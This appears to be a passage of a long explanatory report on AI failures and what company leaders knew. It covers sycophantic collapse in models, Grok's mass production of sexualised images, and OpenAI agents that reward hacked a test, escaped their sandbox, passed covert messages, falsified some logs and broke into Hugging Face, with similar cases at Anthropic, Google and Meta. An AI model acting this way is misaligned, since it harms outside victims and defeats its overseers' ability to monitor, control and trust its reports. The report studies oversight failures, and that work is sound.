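| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Ignorance explains few of these failures. The four models gave the correct position at the outset in 92% to 98% of the false-fact conversations and in all of the others. Some of the models tested also produce visible reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left the correction out.

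The percentages probably overstate how often these models give in during ordinary use, because few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, but a human checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with 88. A model that gives in to a false claim about traffic lights will also not necessarily encourage a delusion.

The most useful finding for someone approving a launch may be that the results depend heavily on the test. Collapses were much rarer when Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with prewritten messages. The length of the conversation also mattered. In the stereotype tests, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave way within five turns but had done so in one conversation out of five by turn 25, so an OpenAI executive who saw only the five-turn results would miss these failures.

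## Elon Musk's statements about Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. OpenAI had admitted within days that its update had gone wrong, but Musk said publicly that he was not aware of any naked images of children. Eight days after his statement, outside researchers estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

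### From the launch to the restrictions

Grok has its own app but also works inside X, the social network, then called Twitter, that Musk bought in 2022. Users can tag Grok in a post for a public reply. On 24 December 2025 Musk encouraged people to try Grok's new image-editing feature, according to The Progressive's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026). Users soon found that they could ask it to undress people in other users' photographs. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-edited picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.

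Musk's posts may have spread the trend, but they probably didn't start it. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and most of the eight days came before Musk's picture.

On 1 January a user complained on X that the feature did not protect children, and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold) also quotes a post from Grok's account the next day: "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The post was a language model's answer to a user's prompt, so it is not evidence that anyone at xAI had identified lapses. On 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload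 it.

By then India had ordered X to review Grok, and on 6 January Britain's technology minister demanded that X act (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Three days later X limited the tool to paying subscribers, which critics called "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The separate Grok app reportedly still did so a week later (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

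### What Musk said on 14 January

Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* quotes Musk's reply to another user on X: "I not [sic] aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He added that Grok makes images only when users request them and "will refuse to produce anything illegal". He wrote that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts caused something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately.

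California's attorney general launched an investigation the same day. Advocacy groups were asking Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores, and Malaysia and Indonesia had turned to bans or legal action, according to Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*. Regulators were worried about sexualised images generally, but Musk's denial covered only explicit images of minors. *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* points out that he did not deny that Grok had made bikini pictures or other sexualised edits.

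Musk's claims about Grok are easier to check than the claim about his own awareness, and they are less well supported. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how short, plain requests worked, so most users did not need to hack anything. By 8 January, X had also removed some images of apparent minors and suspended accounts, so Grok had not refused every request that broke the company's rules.

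### The outside estimate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published its estimate on 22 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results:

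| Category | Images in sample | Share of sample | Estimated total on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so the 101 images of children in it represent about 23,300. Another random sample might easily have contained 20 more or 20 fewer images of children, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For sexualised images as a whole, the sampling error is only about 1%.

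Classification errors could matter more. If the process wrongly classified one in every 1,000 of the other images as showing children, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially when the person may not exist. The Independent adds that CCDH did not examine the prompts, the original photographs or whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million images will therefore show consenting adults, or people who were already wearing swimwear in the original.

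The New York Times (2026) made a separate count, using one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checking a selection by hand. Its total was at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. This is lower than CCDH's figure partly because it leaves out men and children and covers fewer days. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but some of those images were not sexual.

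Sexualised images were a large share of Grok's output in all three measurements. The number involving children is much less certain, but no plausible correction would bring it near zero. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites the estimate. Musk, xAI and X did not reply to the reporters' detailed requests for comment.

### Could Musk have been sincere?

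Musk wrote before CCDH published, so he was not disputing its figures. He also wrote "naked", while CCDH counted sexualised images, which don't have to show nudity. Someone who looked at 100 random Grok images would have had about a 60% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no sexualised image of a child. Musk could therefore have used Grok every day without coming across one.

It is much harder to believe that Musk was unaware of the wider problem. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had contacted his companies about "sexualised images of children" more than five days earlier. Gold had reported AI Forensics' finding that Grok sometimes complied when users asked it to sexualise minors. If Musk knew of these reports, he may have chosen the word "naked" carefully, or he may have been answering a specific accusation in the post he replied to.

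"Literally zero" is ambiguous too. It could mean that Musk had heard of no such images or that none existed. To know that none existed, he would have needed a search of Grok's output. His companies were better placed to do this than anyone else because they had all the images, along with the prompts and original photographs that CCDH did not examine.

Several internal records would help to establish what he knew:

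| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| X's removal logs and reports of suspected child abuse images, up to 14 January | Whether staff had found naked images of children, and when |
| Messages and briefings to Musk in the same weeks | Whether anyone had told him |
| Warnings from safety staff in 2025, with lists of recipients | Whether he knew that the tool carried this risk |
| Tests of the feature before its release | Whether xAI had looked for the problem |
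| Musk's instructions after the first complaints | Whether he had asked for a count |

American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, so there should be dated records of any that X's staff identified. If X had reported naked images of children and nobody told Musk, he was sincere but badly informed. If one of his briefings mentioned them, his statement was false.

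### Musk's part in decisions about safeguards

One anonymous source told Gold that Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" on Grok for a long time. The same source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the surge, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. A second source said that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk himself about inappropriate content from Grok. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could let users make sexual images of children. It isn't clear whether "management" included Musk.

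These accounts suggest that Musk knew in general about this kind of failure, but none shows that he knew about any particular image. The sources are anonymous, although those who spoke to the two news organisations broadly agree.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build a check that makes the model more cautious when an image contains a child. But such checks slow the product down, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. A founder who uses the product daily will notice the blocked requests but not the harmful images that the check prevented.

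xAI had few people to argue for the checks. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, according to two of Siddiqui and colleagues' sources. That team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, so the figure doesn't include everyone who worked on image safety. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, reasoning safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February, as reported in Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

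The reasons for the departures are disputed. A former employee told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," while Musk said some people had left in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Both statements appear in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. xAI answered Gold's questions with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". It later advertised new safety jobs, which suggests it thought it had too few people.

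### The extremist posts of July 2025

Musk had also blamed users for an earlier failure. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI explained the failure more fully and mainly blamed its own update to the software around the model. It said that old instructions in the update had, for 16 hours, made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by X users.

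The two explanations are compatible, since bad instructions can make a model too compliant, but they lead to different remedies. xAI would need to make Grok more resistant to manipulation if users had caused the problem, and to check its own changes better if a faulty update had. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) had already connected the posts with Grok's instructions. In it, Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, said the bigger question was whether users had prodded Grok into the posts or its instructions had been flawed all along.

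In February 2025, xAI blamed an employee for Grok ignoring sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking for approval. Fortune (2025) reports that he described the person as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk had not been involved.

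Each explanation may be true, but none covers who decided what Grok should refuse. In the July case, Musk's first explanation was incomplete, and xAI corrected it within days. The company does not appear to have published a similar technical account of the image case, so "adversarial hacking" remains Musk's main explanation for Grok's failures to refuse.

### Whether close involvement helps

Musk was a constant presence at xAI's offices from May 2025 and sometimes slept there, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with him, told them that he often showed her his messages to the company's engineers. A founder who works this closely with engineers can hear about a fault from them rather than through managers.

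But engineers who know that the founder dislikes restrictions have a reason not to ask him for more. Musk also championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. Like OpenAI's return rate, it can rise when something is going wrong. Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its app store ranking during the scandal.

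His companies were also poorly connected to each other. X's safety teams found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact and had little or no oversight of what Grok posted in public. This fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, because a warning at X could fail to reach the developers at xAI even if nobody hid it.

A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, gives a more favourable picture of Musk. Bellan (2026), in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, reports Kim's claim that Musk told the company to follow the law and test its models properly, but that Ba ignored these orders. Ba allegedly misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk "had to intervene". Kim says xAI fired him in September, just before he was due to present his safety findings. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning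 Grok Safety* (2026) reports that the presentation was for xAI's leadership.

Kim's claims are untested, as eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) notes. He left three months before the image feature spread, and his warnings concerned discrimination and weapons. Musk might therefore have supported testing for those dangers while opposing limits on sexual content. If Kim is right, one executive between Musk and the engineers was enough to keep a warning from reaching Musk, even though Musk was often in the building.

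Musk's close involvement probably gave him better information about the subjects he asked about and worse information about subjects he was known to dislike. But missing information may not be the main explanation for the image case. If staff did raise their concerns with him, he chose to keep the restrictions light despite their warning.

### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. In an update on 14 October, Ofcom (2026) said that it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had broken its duties to protect people from illegal content. It is examining how X assessed the risk, how easily users could report images and how X responded to those reports. If it finds reasonable grounds for a breach, it will issue a provisional view, and X can reply before any final decision. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of images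 in the separate Grok app because of gaps in the law, but the company restricted the app after Ofcom raised the matter.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission's investigation still had no outcome in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, so anyone at X who relied on them would have learned nothing about the image tool. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

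St. Clair sued in January over sexualised images of herself, alleging negligence, according to PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. Plaintiffs in other American cases accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". No court or regulator appears to have made a finding about what Musk or xAI's managers knew.

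French prosecutors have come closest to addressing what Musk knew. They suspect him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 report in *Le Monde* cited by Vergnolle. Proving this would show that he knew about the sexualised images in general and saw a benefit in them. Prosecutors would still need the internal records to show that he knew of any naked images of children when he wrote his post.

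## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026 OpenAI published a dated account of what its own staff saw before a failure became public, something xAI has not done. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. Its staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before then, the first about eight weeks earlier.

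The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

The agents were reward hacking. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The experts who built the test had speculated that a few tasks might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's researchers had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier, and the company calls it a common problem in training and evaluations,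 but its leaders apparently did not know about this particular case.

### What staff saw, and when

OpenAI's report and the summary it published the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before OpenAI made the link |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
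| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the test and find a message board; on-call staff advise that the test can continue | 23 |
| 5 July | After a shared internal service fails, responders find an administrator-level compromise of it | 15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 13 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 4 |
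| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data | 3 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 0 |

The internal team's sighting came about 46 days before the break-in began, the June alert 14 days before, and the July discovery six days before. OpenAI might have prevented the break-in if it had stopped the tests after any of these and not resumed them.

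The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's own account is narrower, saying that in May a team observed one agent's activity on the message board and some instances of forbidden access. The company has not published whether the team understood how the agents were getting out. The phrase "OpenAI knew" also doesn't specify who at the company knew.

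The oddest entry is for 17 July, when OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim. In a disclosure published the day before, which Willison quotes, Hugging Face blamed an automated system resembling those used in security research and said the model behind it was "still not known". OpenAI had been running such a system and had found signs of trouble in it twice in three weeks. A possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI believed its agents could no longer reach anyone, because it had closed the known routes out of its test environment on 5 and 6 July.

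The link came from OpenAI's investigation of the new alert of 19 July, not from anyone remembering the June alert. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

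The monitoring tool raised the last alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

### "Not apparent to leaders"

OpenAI writes that during the repairs of early July, neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' messages was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That description would fit a leader who had never heard of the board and needed someone to report it, one who had heard of it but thought it harmless and needed someone to explain it, or one who received a written report and didn't read it.

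The claim about existence is the more surprising one, because responders had identified a message board only eight days earlier. On 27 June they linked the alert to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. On 5 July responders investigated a compromise of the same service. If the June team had written up its findings, searching recent incidents for the service's name should have turned up that report.

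OpenAI's summary also shows that the sentence covers only the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. The summary doesn't include their names or ranks, or what the managers of the team that saw the agent in May had heard. So one leader at OpenAI could have known about the message board while another was repairing the service without knowing about it.

The company explains this partly by saying that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident, and that recognising it required several specialist teams. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. A researcher who finds one agent leaving a note for another may see a curious result of training, while a security engineer who finds an unauthorised administrator sees an intrusion. Each may handle their own finding competently without learning that the other has half of the explanation.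 When the security team rebuilt the service in July, it erased the message board as a side effect, and the agents had created a new one by the 8th.

The people who responded on 5 July met ordinary standards of care. They took the compromised service offline the same day, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's developer about the flaw the next day. These steps addressed the software flaw but did little to stop the model from looking for another one as soon as the tests restarted.

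### "Could have" and "should have"

On 26 August, OpenAI assessed its own conduct in a technical report and a summary. It wrote in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary has a nearly identical sentence, but there OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have triggered" one.

"Should have" implies that the company fell below a standard, whereas "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of almost any accident that leaves traces. The summary goes further still by listing weaknesses in how OpenAI "responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes of the incident. The technical report has no equally direct admission, though it includes a commitment to look closely at the practices that shaped the response.

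The difference may exist only because the two versions had different editors. Lawyers had more reason to worry about the 37-page report, since WIRED notes that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence and that Alabama's had sent a subpoena that week. Most readers saw the milder version. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), WIRED and The Next Web all quoted "could have", and a spokesperson repeated the phrase when WIRED asked about the missed warnings.

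OpenAI had also released the story in stages. It admitted its agents' involvement on 21 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), it disclosed in early August that the agents had been passing messages for months, in a talk that the organisers of Black Hat, a security conference, had invited it to give. The late May sighting by its own staff became public only on 26 August, so someone judging OpenAI's leaders in July would have had no reason to ask who had ignored a warning.

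### What METR's investigators found

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, about nine a minute, between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chronology lists no alert during this period.

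The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This finding corrects a common account of the motive, such as the one in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, which compares the agents to a pupil who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key.

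Anyone who read the agents' output could have understood much of this. OpenAI's summary quotes written reasoning in which one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". A reader with no specialist knowledge, or a program checking the output, could have seen a problem in that sentence.

Executives may not be able to rely fully on test records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they did, though always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, so a manager who receives a transcript would be wise to ask which kind it is.

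METR's work provides strong evidence about the agents but almost no evidence about OpenAI's managers. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting, and the company's handling of the incident was outside the scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. The evidence about who at OpenAI knew about the agents in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

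### Why nobody told the security chief

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, is the only senior person known to have described what he himself knew. He had written in 2025 that prompt injection was an unsolved problem, so he was hardly naive about agents. In an August post on X, quoted by WIRED, he wrote of early July that "we weren’t aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that his investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different from what we know now".

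WIRED asked why employees who knew about the message board had apparently not told Stuckey or the other executives responsible for security. OpenAI's spokesperson gave no reason, but said that the company could have responded earlier and that its continuing work would improve coordination. WIRED also noted that the shared service failed late on 4 July, while OpenAI dates the alert to 5 July and does not explain the delay.

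Stuckey's statement agrees with the technical report, but his own company produced the report, so it does not independently confirm what he said. He also had an obvious interest in saying he had not known. His statement could be checked against messages, incident tickets and lists of recipients from 27 June, but OpenAI has not released them.

Also in July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey replied in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by The New York Times. "We just felt like they were angry at us," one of the researchers said. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His reaction may help to explain why employees who saw the exchange would hesitate to bring him an awkward finding, although there is no evidence that any did.

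A second outside report stalled in the channel that was supposed to bring it to Stuckey, who acted once he heard about it. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' ChatGPT logs on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report sat in the official programme until he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who were all responsive.

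### The employees who had warned executives

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman published on 29 September, described a warning that did reach senior executives. Two employees had emailed them months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

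The reporters saw the messages, so their account of the exchange does not depend on anyone's memory, but the public has not seen the messages and does not know which executives replied. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from employees, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter. Two employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed these or acted too slowly. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

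Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". He does not deny in the article that the emails exist.

OpenAI's own summary supports the substance of the employees' warning. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the break-in happened. OpenAI later admitted that it had done too little monitoring during testing, as the employees had complained.

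It is less certain that more monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI claims that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour, so they should recognise it. An alert also does not guarantee that the team will intervene. Two weeks before the break-in, the security team received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the test continue.

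The concerns may go back much further. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised doubts internally about OpenAI's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Those early doubts are weak evidence that anyone foresaw agents passing messages in 2026, but they make it harder for the company's leaders to treat the two emails as isolated complaints.

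### Altman's distance from security

OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The article doesn't name the employees or say how many there were. Their claim also doesn't show that Altman was uninformed about serious incidents. He could leave daily decisions to others and still hear about such incidents, as chief executives of large companies usually do.

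There is no public evidence that Altman heard about these incidents before 20 July. The only regular briefings for executive leadership that OpenAI's report mentions took place after the company had understood the scale of the problem. The report mentions the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal group of safety leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board only as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs. If the security leaders did not know about the message board in early July, they could not have told Altman about it then. Research managers might have told him, but nobody has reported that they did.

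Brockman's position is more awkward, since the employees name him as someone who made such decisions. In his best-known comment on the incident, he told Fortune he hoped it could "bring together the industry", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The comment doesn't show whether he read the employees' emails or approved the restart of 7 July.

The same article quotes Chris Krebs, who ran the American government's cybersecurity agency during the first Trump administration. He advised security leaders to go to their boards ready to say whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. A chief executive can ask his staff the same questions without technical training. At OpenAI on 28 June, staff could have accurately answered that they had spotted one the day before and decided to leave it running.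 But Altman would have learned this only if he had asked, or if someone under him had thought the decision unusual enough to mention.

### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that the warning did not reach OpenAI's leaders. This fits the events of late May best. A team saw the agent's behaviour, but six weeks later the leaders handling a compromise of the same service apparently did not know about it. Stuckey's post supports this explanation, as does OpenAI's admission that it escalated the warning signs badly. Its new protocol for escalating such cases is meant to fix the same weakness. All of this evidence comes from the company, which may prefer to admit poor communication rather than poor judgement.

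Another explanation is that the warning reached people who misread it. The June alert is the clearest example, because the responders knew the main facts: agents under test were exchanging messages and moving around the network. On-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes in its summary that the wider implications "were not yet understood". The advice makes sense if the responders thought of the agents as a badly behaved program rather than as something that would keep looking for a way out.

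The third is that people understood the danger and put the schedule first. The executives' reply to the two employees is direct evidence of this, and it is the only evidence for any of the three that did not come from OpenAI. But the emails were about monitoring in general, and the executives who answered them may never have heard of the message board. Resuming the tests two days after finding a compromise also looks hurried, but a team that believed it had fixed the fault would have done the same.

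More than one of these explanations can be true, and they probably apply to different people. Misreading seems the most likely explanation for the June decision, and poor communication for what happened in May, while the deadlines help to explain why no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in July. The remaining doubt is mostly about 27 June. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop, but it has not said whom they advised or why. If they gave that advice because they thought this happened all the time, they misread the alert, but if the reason was that the release could not be delayed, they or their managers chose to put the schedule first.

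### How many alerts looked like this one?

OpenAI's main defence is hindsight. Anyone who reads the timeline now knows which alerts mattered, but the staff did not know at the time. A proper assessment of this defence depends on how many similar cases the staff saw in the same weeks, and OpenAI has not published that number.

Suppose that only one of these cases led to a break-in, and that pausing the test for a day each time would have been enough to catch it:

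| Similar cases between late May and 20 July | Chance that any one of them was the serious one | Days of testing lost by pausing each time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 3 |
| 50 | 2% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 5,000 |

If there were only three cases, letting the test run was indefensible. If there were 5,000, or about 90 a day, nobody could have investigated them all carefully, and it is unfair to single one out afterwards. For the middle row, the decision depends on how the delay compares with the damage from a break-in. The fifty lost days would have been spread over many separate tests. The break-in led OpenAI to shut down a whole family of research models and pause some of its training, and a 2% chance of that would probably have justified a day's pause.

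OpenAI's report contains some hints about the number. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, which suggests that minor cases kept occurring. Most cheating by its models is dull shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. A researcher who saw an agent reach the internet in May could easily have taken it for another of these shortcuts. NASA's engineers became used to damaged O-rings in a similar way.

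*Hindsight* is a weaker defence for June, when responders had investigated the alert and worked out what was happening. It is weakest for 5 July, because an administrator-level compromise that forces a company to take a service offline and rebuild it can hardly have been one of thousands like it.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, rejects the defence even for May, arguing that seeing models message each other or reach the internet is different from failing to notice. That is persuasive if such sightings were rare, and OpenAI does describe cases of agents improvising ways to collaborate during training as rare. But OpenAI found those cases by searching its records after the break-in, so its description shows how often the behaviour occurred, not how many reports of odd behaviour a researcher received in a week.

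Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May. He saw this as an even earlier missed chance, saying, "Imagine if they caught this behaviour in May." OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. The activity is a reason to criticise OpenAI's monitoring, but it doesn't show that a leader ignored a warning, because no one has reported that any employee saw it at the time.

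Even allowing for hindsight, OpenAI's staff also have a better excuse for not foreseeing this particular attack than for not knowing what the models could do. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already suggested that models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure that ability. Its staff could not have known in June that the target would be Hugging Face, but they had just learned that the agents were moving around a network where they did not belong.

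## Late discoveries at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and what leaders told legislators

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and by 24 July it knew that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Google and Meta then learned that their models had done much the same. Anthropic, Google and Meta had not noticed at the time.

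### Six cases and their dates

| Case | When it happened | When and how the company learned | When it disclosed the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August, while staff gathered transcripts for METR | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July, from a search of 141,006 test runs | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July, from its testing contractor | 18 September, after a newspaper report |
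| Meta, one company | Meta gave no date | By 5 August, from the same contractor | 5 August, after a press report |
| OpenAI, a German wiki | Over about two months, including part of June | OpenAI did not say | Early September, after a Reuters report |
| OpenAI, the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. Google confirmed its cases after The Wall Street Journal had written about them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta admitted its case on the day The Information broke the story, and promised a "full retrospective" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

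Companies may fail to notice a problem for months, but once they discover it, any delay in disclosing it is at least partly a choice. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January case and about three months to notice its April case, which it then published within a week. Google apparently learned of its May cases in late July and confirmed them about seven weeks later. OpenAI knew about the Medicare case for between 10 and 40 days before it told the government.

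Companies can have good reasons to delay publishing, such as giving victims time to fix their systems. But Anthropic published while it was still trying to reach one of its three victims, and protected them by leaving out their names. The two it had reached had not detected the intrusion, so a company can't count on victims to alert it to a failure.

### A contractor between the developer and the test

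The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv. A separate case that OpenAI reported on 4 August also happened in an Irregular test, according to ComplexDiscovery. In these "capture-the-flag" tests, a model has to find secret text hidden on the computers of a fictional company.

Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, which stated that there was no internet access, but the simulated network that Irregular supplied did have it. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

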